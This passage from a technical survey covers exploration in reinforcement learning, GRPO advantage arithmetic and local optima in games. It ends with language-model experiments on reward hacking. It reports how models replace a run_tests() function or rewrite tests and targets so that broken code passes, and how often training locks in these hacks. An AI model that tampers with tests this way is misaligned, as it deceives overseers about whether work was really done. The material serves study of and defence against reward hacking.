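advantage of the discovery = √(G − 1).

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out the reward gap Δ. If one intended solution scores 1.0 among fifteen shortcuts at 0.6, it gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, and each shortcut gets about −0.26. The advantages would be the same if the intended solution had scored 0.61. RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give the intended solution +0.4 in the first case and +0.01 in the second.

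Ignoring the size of the gap helps a discovery that always beats the shortcut, but it can make training favour the wrong strategy when a strategy's results vary. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses models that may decline to answer and that lose points for wrong answers. When only one rollout in the group answers, GRPO treats a penalty of 9 the same as a penalty of 1. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining earns nothing. A model that answers correctly 60% of the time then loses 3 points per answer on average. GRPO still makes answers more common while they are rare, because they are right more often than wrong.

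The opposite error can suppress an intended solution. Suppose the shortcut earns 0.3, while honest attempts earn 1.0 in 40% of cases and nothing otherwise, for a higher average of 0.4. In GRPO, a lone honest attempt among fifteen shortcuts gets an advantage of +3.87 when it succeeds and −3.87 when it fails. Its average advantage is −0.77, so GRPO makes honest attempts rarer, whereas RLOO would give them an average advantage of +0.1. Standardisation therefore favours a rare strategy only if it beats the shortcut more than half the time, even when its average reward is higher.

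Larger groups are more likely to include a rare strategy, but each discovery changes the policy less. In a group of 256, a lone discovery has an advantage of about 16, but the update averages over all 256 rollouts. The strategy's logit therefore rises by 0.06 times the learning rate, compared with 0.24 times in a group of 16. Since the larger group contains a discovery about 14 times as often, the average increase per group is still roughly four times as large, but it requires 16 times as many samples.

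### What has to happen after the discovery

With a group of 16 and a learning rate of 1, one discovery multiplies the odds of the intended solution against the shortcut by about 1.6. The intended solution's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.0016, so the next group has a 2.6% chance of containing it again. The policy could easily sample another forty groups without a second discovery.

If no failures remain, the policy in this model keeps all of its gain between discoveries. The intended solution then reaches a probability of one half after about 14 groups that contain it, or roughly 170 groups in all. More than a third of those groups come before the first discovery. At a learning rate of 0.1, each discovery raises the odds by only 5%, and reaching one half takes about 1,300 groups. If failures do remain, every group that contains failures but no discovery reverses part of the gain.

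One discovery is enough to start rapid growth if it raises the strategy's probability to about 1/G, where G is the group size, because most groups then contain another example of the strategy. For groups of 16, this threshold is about 6%. At a learning rate of 1, a strategy that starts at 4% crosses the threshold after one discovery, while one that starts at 0.1% needs eight or nine.

Language models add requirements that don't arise with separate logits. The update raises the probability of one sequence of tokens, so the strategy spreads only if the change carries over to other wordings and, ideally, to other prompts. Updates from those other prompts must also not undo the change before the next discovery. GRPO's clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability, may also hold back the rare tokens the new strategy depends on.

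### Equal rewards: why the leader keeps gaining

Chance has its most lasting effect when two strategies earn the same reward, because no difference in score brings diverging runs back together. In Geodesic's simulation, described earlier, runs from an even start ended with different mixtures of two equally good strategies. The feedback behind this follows from the exact-gradient formula. Let A and B both earn the best reward r, and let J be the policy's average reward. Their advantages are equal, so the gap between their logits grows at the rate

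(π(A) − π(B)) × (r − J).

The second factor is positive as long as the policy still uses any worse strategy. If A leads, the first factor is positive too, so the lead grows, which keeps the first factor positive. Geodesic proves the result this way and credits an earlier proof to Barzdukas and colleagues.

The earlier proof shows that exp(−θ(B)) − exp(−θ(A)) stays constant throughout training when the rewards are equal. The sum of the logits also stays constant, because their updates always add up to zero. With one worse strategy, these two facts determine the policy's path, and so the size of A's lead. If the policy starts with A at 6%, B at 4% and failure at 90%, A accounts for about 92% of successes by the time failures have fallen to 1%. If it starts with A at 30% and B at 20%, which is the same 3-to-2 ratio, A's share reaches only about 83%. A small initial preference therefore matters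 more on tasks the model rarely succeeds at initially.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the trailing strategy disappears completely in the limit, but in this model it does. The failure's logit falls without bound, so with a constant sum some other logit must rise without bound, and the constant difference prevents B's from doing so. This result depends on the update rule. Barzdukas and colleagues also note that natural policy gradient keeps the ratio between equally rewarded strategies fixed, so a 60:40 split would remain 60:40.

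Chance in sampling can lead a model to favour one correct solution over others that began equally likely. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares GRPO to a Pólya urn, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The comparison explains why identical starts can lead to different ends, but not why one solution takes over completely, since the standard urn settles at a random mixture of colours. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) instead uses a model of random drift from population genetics. In its equations, GRPO without noise doesn't change the balance among correct solutions, but the noise from finite batches shifts that balance at random until one solution or a small set remains.

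For a single prompt, though, this drift stops once every rollout succeeds, because all advantages are then zero. Training that does not subtract the average reward has no such stopping point. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. The variety of its paths kept shrinking even after it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. With that reward, every valid path the model samples becomes more likely, including those it already favours.

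### Evidence from planted strategies

Another experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues partly tests whether the lead grows in a real language model. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on a mixture of three behaviours, each of which answered questions labelled with years up to a cutoff and refused questions with later labels. The cutoffs were 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the behaviours supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples respectively. The researchers then applied GRPO to questions labelled 2025, on which the 2025 and 2026 behaviours earn the same reward. The 2025 behaviour rose to 81%. At the original 3-to-1 ratio, the 2026 behaviour would have had 27%, bringing the total above 100%. The 2025 behaviour's lead must therefore have grown, provided the model began with roughly the proportions in its examples.

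Training on questions labelled 2026, which only the last behaviour answers correctly, then raised that behaviour to 96%, so it had still been common enough to recover. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout, because none of the three behaviours answers them correctly.

In a larger version, the researchers planted 20 behaviours, each of which answered questions under three of six labels. Training on three labels raised the probability of the one behaviour that answered all three from roughly 5% to nearly 100%. These experiments show that GRPO can select among strategies that already appear regularly. They provide little evidence about discovery, because a strategy with a probability of 5% appears in about a third of groups of eight sampled answers.

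Geodesic applies the same mathematics to a model's reasons for acting. In this version of its toy model, an aligned and a misaligned pattern of cognition earn identical rewards in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere, while a third pattern mostly fails. Three runs with different initial shares of the first two patterns produced indistinguishable training curves, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well outside the training conditions. The simulation uses chosen numbers, and Geodesic presents it as a source of intuitions, not as proof that language models behave this way.

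### When the shortcut earns more

In Geodesic's variant, where honest attempts get a reward of 0.8 and hacking gets 1.0, a policy that starts out equally likely to do either shifts to hacking under exact gradients. Starting with a low probability of hacking only delays this shift, but the delay can be long, because the escape time from the last section applies with the roles reversed. Once the policy has stopped failing, a hack that starts at probability 0.001 with a reward advantage of 0.2 needs about 2,500 time units to reach a probability of one half.

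Sampling makes a good starting point less reliable. From some starting points, what the simulated runs sampled in the first few steps spread them widely between honest work and hacking. Even when a starting point stayed honest under exact gradients for the same number of steps, sampled runs from it sometimes ended in hacking, because the policy happened to sample the hack early and training reinforced it.

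Geodesic's model uses average rewards, so it doesn't show which tasks would create pressure to hack under GRPO. Suppose the language model can always solve 80% of the tasks and never the other 20%. On a task it can solve, an honest solution and a hack both earn 1.0, so GRPO favors neither. On a task it can't solve, a single hack among fifteen honest failures receives the full advantage of 3.87. All of the pressure to hack therefore comes from the tasks the language model can't solve, and adding more of them would increase that pressure.

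### Committing too early

Subtracting the group average protects a policy from a trap that affects some other methods. The amount a method subtracts from each reward is its *baseline*. Researchers long valued baselines mainly for reducing the variance of the gradient estimate, but *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that a baseline can also determine whether training finds the best strategy.

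The paper's simplest example has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and uses natural policy gradient with a fixed baseline of −1. Even the worse action's reward is one point above the baseline, so each time the policy samples that action, the update makes it more likely. Of 100 runs of 200 steps, 5% ended on the worse action with the smallest step size, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest. The paper proves that such a policy can keep choosing the worse action forever.

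A second example resembles the coding task. Three actions earn 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy chooses them about 0.6%, 12% and 88% of the time. The researchers compared a low and a high baseline that produce the same variance. Some of the 15 runs with the low baseline ended on the action worth 0.7, while all 15 with the high baseline reached the best action. All 15 runs that used the policy's average reward as the baseline also reached the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that the average-reward baseline makes natural policy gradient converge to the best policy. This baseline works because it makes the updates less aggressive, even though their variance can still grow without limit.

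*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) measures a method's aggressiveness by its *committal rate*, which is how fast the total probability of all other actions shrinks when the policy samples the same action at every step. If that probability shrinks in proportion to 1/t^α after t steps, the committal rate is α. The paper proves that a method is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every action worse than the best one.

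The reason is the chance of never trying another action, which is the product of the first action's probabilities over all steps. If the other actions have a total probability of 1 ÷ (t + 1) at step t, the chance of sampling none of them in T steps is 1 ÷ (T + 1), which tends to zero. If their total probability instead starts at 1/4 and halves at every step, the chance of never sampling any of them is about 58%. The committal rate is exactly 1 for the plain softmax gradient, but infinite for the gradient rescaled to a fixed length and for natural policy gradient without a suitable baseline.

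This reverses the ranking from the last section, where natural policy gradient escaped the shortcut in 17 time units and the plain gradient took tens of thousands. Mei and colleagues prove a trade-off for a broad class of methods that cannot tell good actions from bad ones in advance. Such a method can reach the best policy with certainty, but if it converges faster than in proportion to 1 ÷ t, it has some chance of settling on a worse one. They suggest this trade-off is why practical methods based on natural policy gradient, including proximal policy optimization, give such different results with different random seeds.

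GRPO and RLOO do not fit neatly into this classification. A group in which every rollout takes the same action leaves the policy unchanged, so by the paper's definition their committal rate is zero. That satisfies the condition, but the paper shows that the condition isn't sufficient, because a method that never updates also satisfies it. For GRPO, the danger is groups that contain both shortcuts and failures but not the intended solution. Updating on these groups makes the intended solution rarer.

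Running several seeds and keeping the best is reasonable when failures are due to chance. If each run fails with probability 22%, three independent runs all fail about 1% of the time. But if only one run in a hundred finds the better strategy, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it. Selection also relies on the measured reward, so it favors runs that hack the reward when hacking scores higher.

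### Guarantees in the limit and runs of a few hundred steps

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) later proved that the plain softmax gradient, with a small constant learning rate, eventually reaches the best policy with probability 1 in problems with a single decision. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this to any constant learning rate, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. The proof shows that the method never ends up sampling only one action forever, because its updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain.

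The paper's simulations show that, despite this guarantee, a finite run can end far from the best policy. They used four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, starting from equal probabilities, with ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. At rates of 1 and 10, every run quickly approached the best policy. After a million steps, one of the ten runs at a rate of 100 was still far from it, as were three of the ten at 1,000.

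The paper calls the reason for these longer plateaus unclear, but a short calculation suggests one. Suppose the policy takes the shortcut for a reward of 0.6, the intended solution has probability 0.001, and training uses one rollout per update and no baseline. Each shortcut the policy samples makes the intended solution slightly rarer, and a larger learning rate makes it rarer faster. The chance that the policy has still not sampled the intended solution is then approximately:

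| Learning rate | After 300 steps | After 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88% | 46% |
| 100 | 97% | 91% |

In every row, the policy will eventually sample the intended solution with probability 1. With the average reward as the baseline and no failures, the solution would keep its probability of 0.001, so the chance of missing it would be 74% after 300 steps and practically zero after a million. The baseline makes a large difference in the long run but almost none in the first 300 steps, when the starting probability and the number of rollouts matter far more.

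Guarantees for a fixed number of steps do exist, but they require small learning rates. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, bounds the total reward that the method loses by not always choosing the best action. The bound holds if the learning rate is at most of the order of

(smallest reward gap)² ÷ (largest reward gap × log of the number of steps),

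a requirement that Lattimore calls disappointing. If the best strategy's lead over the second-best shrinks tenfold while the largest gap stays the same, the permitted learning rate shrinks a hundredfold, and the bound on the lost reward becomes a hundred times larger.

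## Experiments in games and simulated robots: which traps exploration is known to solve

Much of the direct evidence that exploration can get a policy out of a local optimum comes from games and simulations, because researchers there usually know whether a better strategy exists. People have already finished the video game, or the researchers designed the simulated maze themselves. Someone training a language model seldom knows this. Researchers in this field call the policy an *agent*, and most of their agents start from random behaviour rather than pretraining.

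### The combination lock

The *combination lock* is the simplest problem on which random exploration fails. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to work by Koenig and Simmons. In a ten-step version, the agent chooses between two buttons at each step. The correct button leads to the next step, and the wrong one ends the rollout. Ten correct choices in a row earn a reward of 1, and anything else earns nothing.

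An agent that presses buttons at random succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, so it needs 1,024 rollouts on average to succeed once. With 20 steps it needs about a million, and with 30 about a billion. Until the first success, every rollout gets zero reward, and *Curious Explorer* (2021) notes that in problems of this type, gradients estimated from random rollouts are zero. Raising the policy's entropy doesn't help, because choosing between the two buttons at random already gives the highest possible entropy.

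*Count-based optimism* solves the lock much faster. The agent counts how often it has pressed each button at each step, and treats any button it has not yet tried at that step as if it led to the full reward. If the first press is wrong and earns no reward, the agent presses the other button in the next rollout and reaches the second step, where it has tried neither button. Each failure permanently rules out one wrong button, and the lock has only ten, so the agent opens it by the eleventh rollout. A 30-step lock takes at most 31 rollouts.

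The agent saves so much time because it plans ahead. An untried button at step seven raises the value of the six choices that lead there, so the agent repeats those six exactly and experiments only at the seventh. The common alternative, ε-greedy, takes a random action some of the time and the best-known action otherwise. Before the first success it has no best-known action, so it presses each button with probability 1/2, as *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

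If outcomes are partly random, an optimistic agent has to try each button several times, so it needs a bonus that shrinks with the number of tries n, such as 1/√n. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) compares the total reward that each method loses while it learns. The loss grows exponentially with the number of steps for ε-greedy, but only polynomially with the number of steps, states and actions for suitably designed optimistic methods.

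The lock becomes a trap if the wrong button at the first step gives a small reward, say 0.1. For an agent that acts randomly afterwards, the expected reward from pressing the right button is only (1/2)⁹, or about 0.002, so a policy gradient method learns to press the wrong one. The optimistic agent presses the wrong button once, receives 0.1, and then tries the other button because it might lead to a reward of 1.

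Trainers can also change the task instead of the agent. *TorsionNet* (2020) analyses training on a one-step lock, then a two-step lock, and so on, so that each new lock adds only one unfamiliar choice. The number of samples random exploration needs then grows roughly with the cube of the lock's length instead of doubling with every step, but somebody has to supply the shorter locks.

### A maze in which the distance to the goal misleads

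The lock gives no feedback until the end, but many tasks give the agent plenty of feedback that is misleading. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) studied this problem with a simulated robot in a maze. Small neural networks controlled the robot, and an evolutionary algorithm bred new networks from the highest-scoring ones. In the standard version, a network scored higher the closer the robot was to the goal when time ran out. The maze had dead ends that ran close to the goal, so a robot in a dead end had to give up some of its score before it could do better.

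The alternative, *novelty search*, did not use the goal to choose which networks to breed from. It scored each network by the average distance between its robot's final position and the nearest final positions of other robots, including an archive of earlier ones. A robot that ended in the same dead end as many others therefore scored almost nothing. A control scored networks at random. Each run stopped when a robot reached the goal or after 250,000 evaluations.

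| Maze | Novelty search | Distance to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

On the hard maze, scoring robots by their distance to the goal worked no better than scoring them at random. The two main methods differed only in how they scored the robots, so comparing them gives good evidence that exploration can overcome a true local optimum.

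The last row of the table is for a maze with two outer walls removed. A robot there could always end up somewhere new by driving into empty space in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search had worked in the enclosed maze because the easiest way to reach a new place was to learn to get around walls. The researchers also had to decide what counts as a new behaviour. They compared final positions, which was a natural choice for a maze, but the method still worked when they compared 200 positions along the route.

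### Rewarding the unfamiliar in Montezuma's Revenge

Counting visits works only if the agent returns to the same states. In a video game, almost every screen differs slightly from all earlier ones, so most counts would stay at one. The usual test case is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player moves through rooms, collects keys and avoids enemies. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018).

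Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the count with the prediction error of a neural network. They gave one network random, fixed parameters and trained a second to predict its output on each screen the agent saw. The second network's error is low on screens like those it has often trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, so the researchers added it to the game's own score as an exploration bonus.

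Proximal policy optimization averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* with this bonus and 2,497 without it, while human players average 4,753. On *Venture*, the bonus raised the average from 0 to 1,859. Even agents trained only on the bonus, rather than the game's score, found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. But the bonus made little difference on *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and on *Pitfall!* neither version found any positive reward.

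Burda and colleagues also describe a trap that the bonus did not overcome. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the player must get through two doors at the end, so it has to save two keys by leaving easier doors shut. Opening an easy door earns points at once, and the agent nearly always did so, rarely saving enough keys. Saving keys leads to a higher score, but only after several coordinated sacrifices, much like the consolation-prize lock. They conclude that their bonus works for exploring the consequences of short-term decisions but not for plans of this length.

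### The noisy television

A bonus for prediction errors can itself trap an agent. Suppose the agent earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict what it will see next, and it finds a television showing static. It can never learn to predict the static, so it keeps earning the bonus and has no reason to leave.

Burda and colleagues saw this happen without a television in Montezuma's Revenge, using a version of the game that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent given a bonus for failing to predict the result of its actions ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it could not predict whether one more step would carry it across. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for the agent with no bonus.

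Random network distillation avoids this problem because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen, so there is no randomness to predict. But once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stayed unfamiliar because they were hard to reach. The agent maximises the exploration bonus as well as the game's reward, so the bonus can create a shortcut of its own.

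### Forgetting a promising place, and failing to get back to it

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, proposed two reasons why bonuses had fallen short on games like these.

The first is *detachment*. An agent that starts between two mazes might explore half of the west maze, then wander into the east maze and explore all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze would still earn a bonus, but the agent has already used up the bonus on the path there, and its network has probably forgotten the way.

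The second is *derailment*. Agents usually explore by adding random actions throughout a rollout, including on the way back to a promising place. If that place is 100 exact actions from the start and the agent makes a random wrong move 5% of the time, it gets there in about 0.6% of rollouts, and more randomness lowers that rate further.

Go-Explore addresses both problems by keeping an archive of the situations it has reached. To keep the archive manageable, it shrinks each screen to a coarse greyscale image and treats screens with the same reduced image as one situation, or *cell*. It then repeatedly picks a cell, restores the game to that point, takes random actions, and adds any new cells to the archive. If it finds a better route to a known cell, it replaces the old route. This first phase produces successful sequences of actions but not a policy that can cope with small disturbances,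 so a second phase trains one using those sequences as demonstrations.

*First return, then explore* (2020, published in *Nature* in 2021), by the same researchers, reports that Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against a previous best of 11,618. The result on Pitfall! is more relevant to local optima. Many actions there lose a few points and rewards are very rare, so ordinary agents learn to stand still or move around near the start, and score about zero. Go-Explore averaged 6,954 points, slightly above the human average of 6,463. Its archive keeps a new cell even if the agent lost points reaching it, so a small loss doesn't stop the search.

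Another experiment used a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for placing an object on a particular shelf. Proximal policy optimization received no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's exploration phase used. Neither did an agent with a count-based bonus that used the same cells as Go-Explore, over the same number of frames. After its second phase, Go-Explore succeeded in 99% of trials. Both Go-Explore and the count-based agent described the robot's situation with the same cells, so that description can't explain the difference. Restoring the simulator might, since the count-based agent had to start every attempt from the beginning. But a version of Go-Explore that returned to its cells by playing, rather than by restoring the simulator, still averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, with extra help from cells that recorded the room, the agent's position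 and the keys it held.

### A cheetah on its back and a boat going in circles

In all these cases, the strategy that the researchers wanted also scored higher. Two well-known stuck agents show why this matters.

In one training run on a standard benchmark that rewards forward movement, a simulated cheetah learned to flip over and push itself along on its back. Random movements may have first made it fall forward, which earned more than standing still. A stronger push may then have turned the fall into a flip, which earned a little more. After that, sliding on its back would have been easier to learn than getting up and running. Running upright would have earned more, so better exploration could have helped the cheetah escape this local optimum.

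The second agent steered a boat in the racing game *CoastRunners*, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for making progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

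The check from the first section, scoring the intended solution directly, distinguishes the two agents, although both look stuck in a silly habit. Running earns more reward than sliding, but finishing the race earns less than circling. More exploration would not have corrected the boat's behavior, though it might have led the boat to a place where circling scored even higher.

Searching for variety can turn up exploits in the same way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Batra and colleagues searched for simulated humanoid gaits that covered every possible share of time with each foot on the ground. They had removed the rule that ended an attempt when the body dropped too low, and the search found a way to move without using the feet. This result is a success for collecting different gaits, but it would be a failure if the aim were to walk.

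### The bicycle and potential-based shaping

DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's targets as a *shaping reward*, a reward for intermediate steps meant to make the final goal easier to learn. Shaping is an obvious way to help an agent learn a combination lock, because it gives the agent feedback before the end, but it can also change which strategy is best.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning the reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal.

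Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* simplify the problem to a row of a few positions. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the trainer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, the agent earns 2 points for a move forward and loses 1 for a move back. It therefore gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and without a time limit it can earn more than 100 this way.

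The remedy is to take the 3 points away again when the agent moves back. Then a move forward earns 2, a move back costs 4, and the pair costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), whose paper the slides present, turned this into a general rule. The trainer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be an estimate of how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the added reward is

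F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action and γ the discount factor. When these amounts are added up over a rollout, with the usual discounting, all the intermediate potentials cancel. Only the potential of the last state, suitably discounted, minus that of the first is left. If every rollout ends with a potential of zero, the shaping changes the total by −Φ(first state), whatever the agent did in between.

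Every policy's average reward from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. The paper also proves that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A trainer who uses such a change therefore needs to know more about the task.

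Under the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the original reward, including any mistakes in that ranking. If a trainer added it to the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon would still score higher than finishing the race. Shaping also preserves local optima, because it shifts every policy's average return by the same constant. A policy that no small change could improve before shaping still can't be improved by a small change afterward.

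Shaping can change how quickly the agent learns. Ng, Harada and Russell tested it on a grid where the agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one. They used a potential based on the estimated number of steps left and found that it substantially shortened learning. Shaping helps most with methods that estimate the value of each state and update those estimates after every step, because it gives them useful feedback before information about the goal has spread back to earlier states through repeated updates.

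### What carries over to language models

The arithmetic of the lock applies to language models too, but a pretrained model does not choose tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random choice would produce a particular ten-token phrase once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Pretraining rules out nearly all of the alternatives, so the effective length of the lock is the number of decisions the model might get wrong. If a solution depends on ten such decisions and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 35% of rollouts. If it gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in ten billion rollouts, far less often than an agent choosing between two buttons at random. A model's strong habits can therefore make exploration unnecessary or nearly hopeless, depending on whether they suit the task.

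Go-Explore provides some evidence that a partly trained policy explores well. When it used a policy to return to its cells, sampling actions from that policy uncovered over four times as many cells as taking random actions. But the policy had been trained to reach new places, whereas a language model's habits come mostly from imitating text. Fine-tuning can also destroy useful habits. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) treats this as the central difficulty in fine-tuning pretrained agents, and its test cases include Montezuma's Revenge.

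Exploration bonuses are harder to transfer, although researchers have adapted several of them to language models. A model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so a simple count would treat nearly every answer as new. The trainer has to decide which answers to treat as the same, much as Go-Explore groups similar states into cells. A model can also always find a new wording that brings it no closer to a solution, which is the same problem as in the maze without outer walls.

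Returning to an earlier point is much easier in text than in most environments, because the model's state is just the prompt and the text written so far. A trainer can store any prefix and continue from it as often as needed. In the example with ten decisions at 10% each, restarting from the last correct prefix would take about ten samples per decision, or about 100 instead of ten billion. If the model runs commands, the trainer also has to restore the files and running programs, and cannot restore a website that the model has changed.

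This saving depends on knowing which prefixes are correct. A new room in a game looks different on the screen, but the first half of a sound proof may look much like the first half of a failed one. Using prefixes of a known solution avoids this problem. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* trained an agent by starting each rollout from a carefully chosen point in one recorded success, and a trainer could do the same with a worked solution. The model must still learn to write the prefix itself, or it will only be good at finishing answers that have been started for it. Go-Explore needs its second phase for a similar reason.

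Potential-based shaping transfers least well to methods such as GRPO and RLOO when they score each answer as a whole. All rollouts for a prompt start from the same state, so if they also end with a potential of zero, the shaping adds the same amount to each rollout's score. Subtracting the group average removes this amount, leaving the advantages unchanged. For these methods, partial credit affects training only if it changes the differences between the answers' total scores, and then the theorem no longer guarantees that the best strategy stays the same.

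## Language-model experiments with a known loophole: which strategy training settles on

Researchers can train a language model on a task with a known loophole, so that they know which strategies are available and what each one scores. A program can then classify each rollout as correct, hacking or neither to show which strategy becomes dominant.

### What the shortcuts earn

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on LeetCode programming problems. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model writes its own function with that name, its version replaces the real tests. Code that compiles earns a reward of 0.5, and passing the tests, real or replaced, earns another 3. A correct solution and a successful hack therefore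 both earn 3.5.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the same loophole and reward. It also includes a second task, in which the prompt asks for minimal code that passes the examples shown, and code that passes only those examples earns full marks.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the number game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model edits one file with the problem and its solution, and another with the test. It earns full reward if the test passes, whether it found a valid expression, changed the target to a number it could reach, or rewrote the test to accept anything.

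In all these tasks, a successful shortcut scores the same as a correct solution, but more than the average attempt at one, because many attempts fail. On the standard problems in Wong and colleagues' study, the model could initially solve about 20%, so an honest attempt scored about 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 on average if the code compiled. In Countdown-Code, one model reached 78% correct answers when its earlier training data contained no hacks. A version that had seen a few hacks ended up hacking in 96% of its answers.

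A policy that settles on the shortcut in these tasks has therefore probably reached the maximum of a wrong reward, as in the second variant of the coding example. The experiments still tell us about exploration, because they show what determines whether and when a policy finds the higher-scoring strategy.

### Problem difficulty

Wong and colleagues trained a model on three sets of 992 problems, with ten random seeds for each set. The model initially solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. They counted a run as hacking once hacks outnumbered correct answers. All ten runs on the hard set hacked, compared with six of the ten on the easy set, where hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

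The easier problems might only have slowed hacking down, so the researchers continued the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps. The hacking rates hardly changed, which suggests that the four clean runs were not about to start hacking. This evidence is weaker if the extra steps used a very low learning rate, since they would then change little, and the rate in the standard runs falls towards zero by the end. All ten easy runs used the same starting policy and problems, and the seed changed only the order of the problems and the random sampling. The split between six and four therefore seems due to chance, as in the lock-in that the theory describes.

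GRPO's advantage formula suggests why difficulty matters. When every success in a group earns the same reward and every failure earns the same lower reward, the advantage of each success is

√(number of failures ÷ number of successes).

For a group of 16 that contains one hack, this gives:

| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 |
| 3 | 1.73 |
| 7 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.48 |
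| 15 | 0 |

Correct answers in a group reduce the reinforcement a hack receives, and each one gets the same advantage as the hack. With three correct answers and one hack in the group, honest solving gets three times as much total reinforcement as hacking.

Wong and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for each test passed. This raised the average score in a group, so the first 50 hacks in a run received smaller advantages. Hacking spread slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant, and hacking ended up about as common as it was without partial credit. Lowering the advantage of early hacks therefore has little effect if the model still fails most of the problems.

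Difficulty may also make the model try the hack more often before training reinforces it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, without training them further, on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. The models could read a hidden solution file or exploit a bug in the game's code, and a win by either hack counted the same as a win by play. In most combinations of model and game, the models hacked more often as the game became harder. If a model in training behaves similarly, harder problems give it more hacks to reinforce and fewer correct answers to compete with them.

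### Predicting when hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, with more than 19 million rollouts. They varied the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per prompt, the learning rate and other settings, and called each combination a recipe. They defined the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. In the test-replacement task, they also counted correct solutions as hacks if they came with a rigged test function, so the onset depends on how common tampering is rather than how often the code is wrong.

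Models that hacked more often before training did not reliably reach the onset sooner. Some policies with a higher initial hacking rate took much longer than policies that had hardly hacked at all. The theory gives a reason to expect this, since a strategy's growth also depends on its advantage and on how well learning from one problem generalizes to others.

Chance also affects the onset. For each of eight recipes on the larger model, Deng and colleagues repeatedly divided ten runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 24% on average, and by 45% for the recipe that put the most hack-prone problems last. A study that compares one run of each recipe could easily rank them wrongly.

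SimHack, the simulator the paper is named after, tries to predict the whole distribution of onsets without running the training. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct, hacking or other outcome, estimated from rollouts of the starting policy. At each simulated step, it picks the problems the recipe would use, draws outcomes from the stored probabilities, computes each outcome's advantage as GRPO would, and then updates the probabilities.

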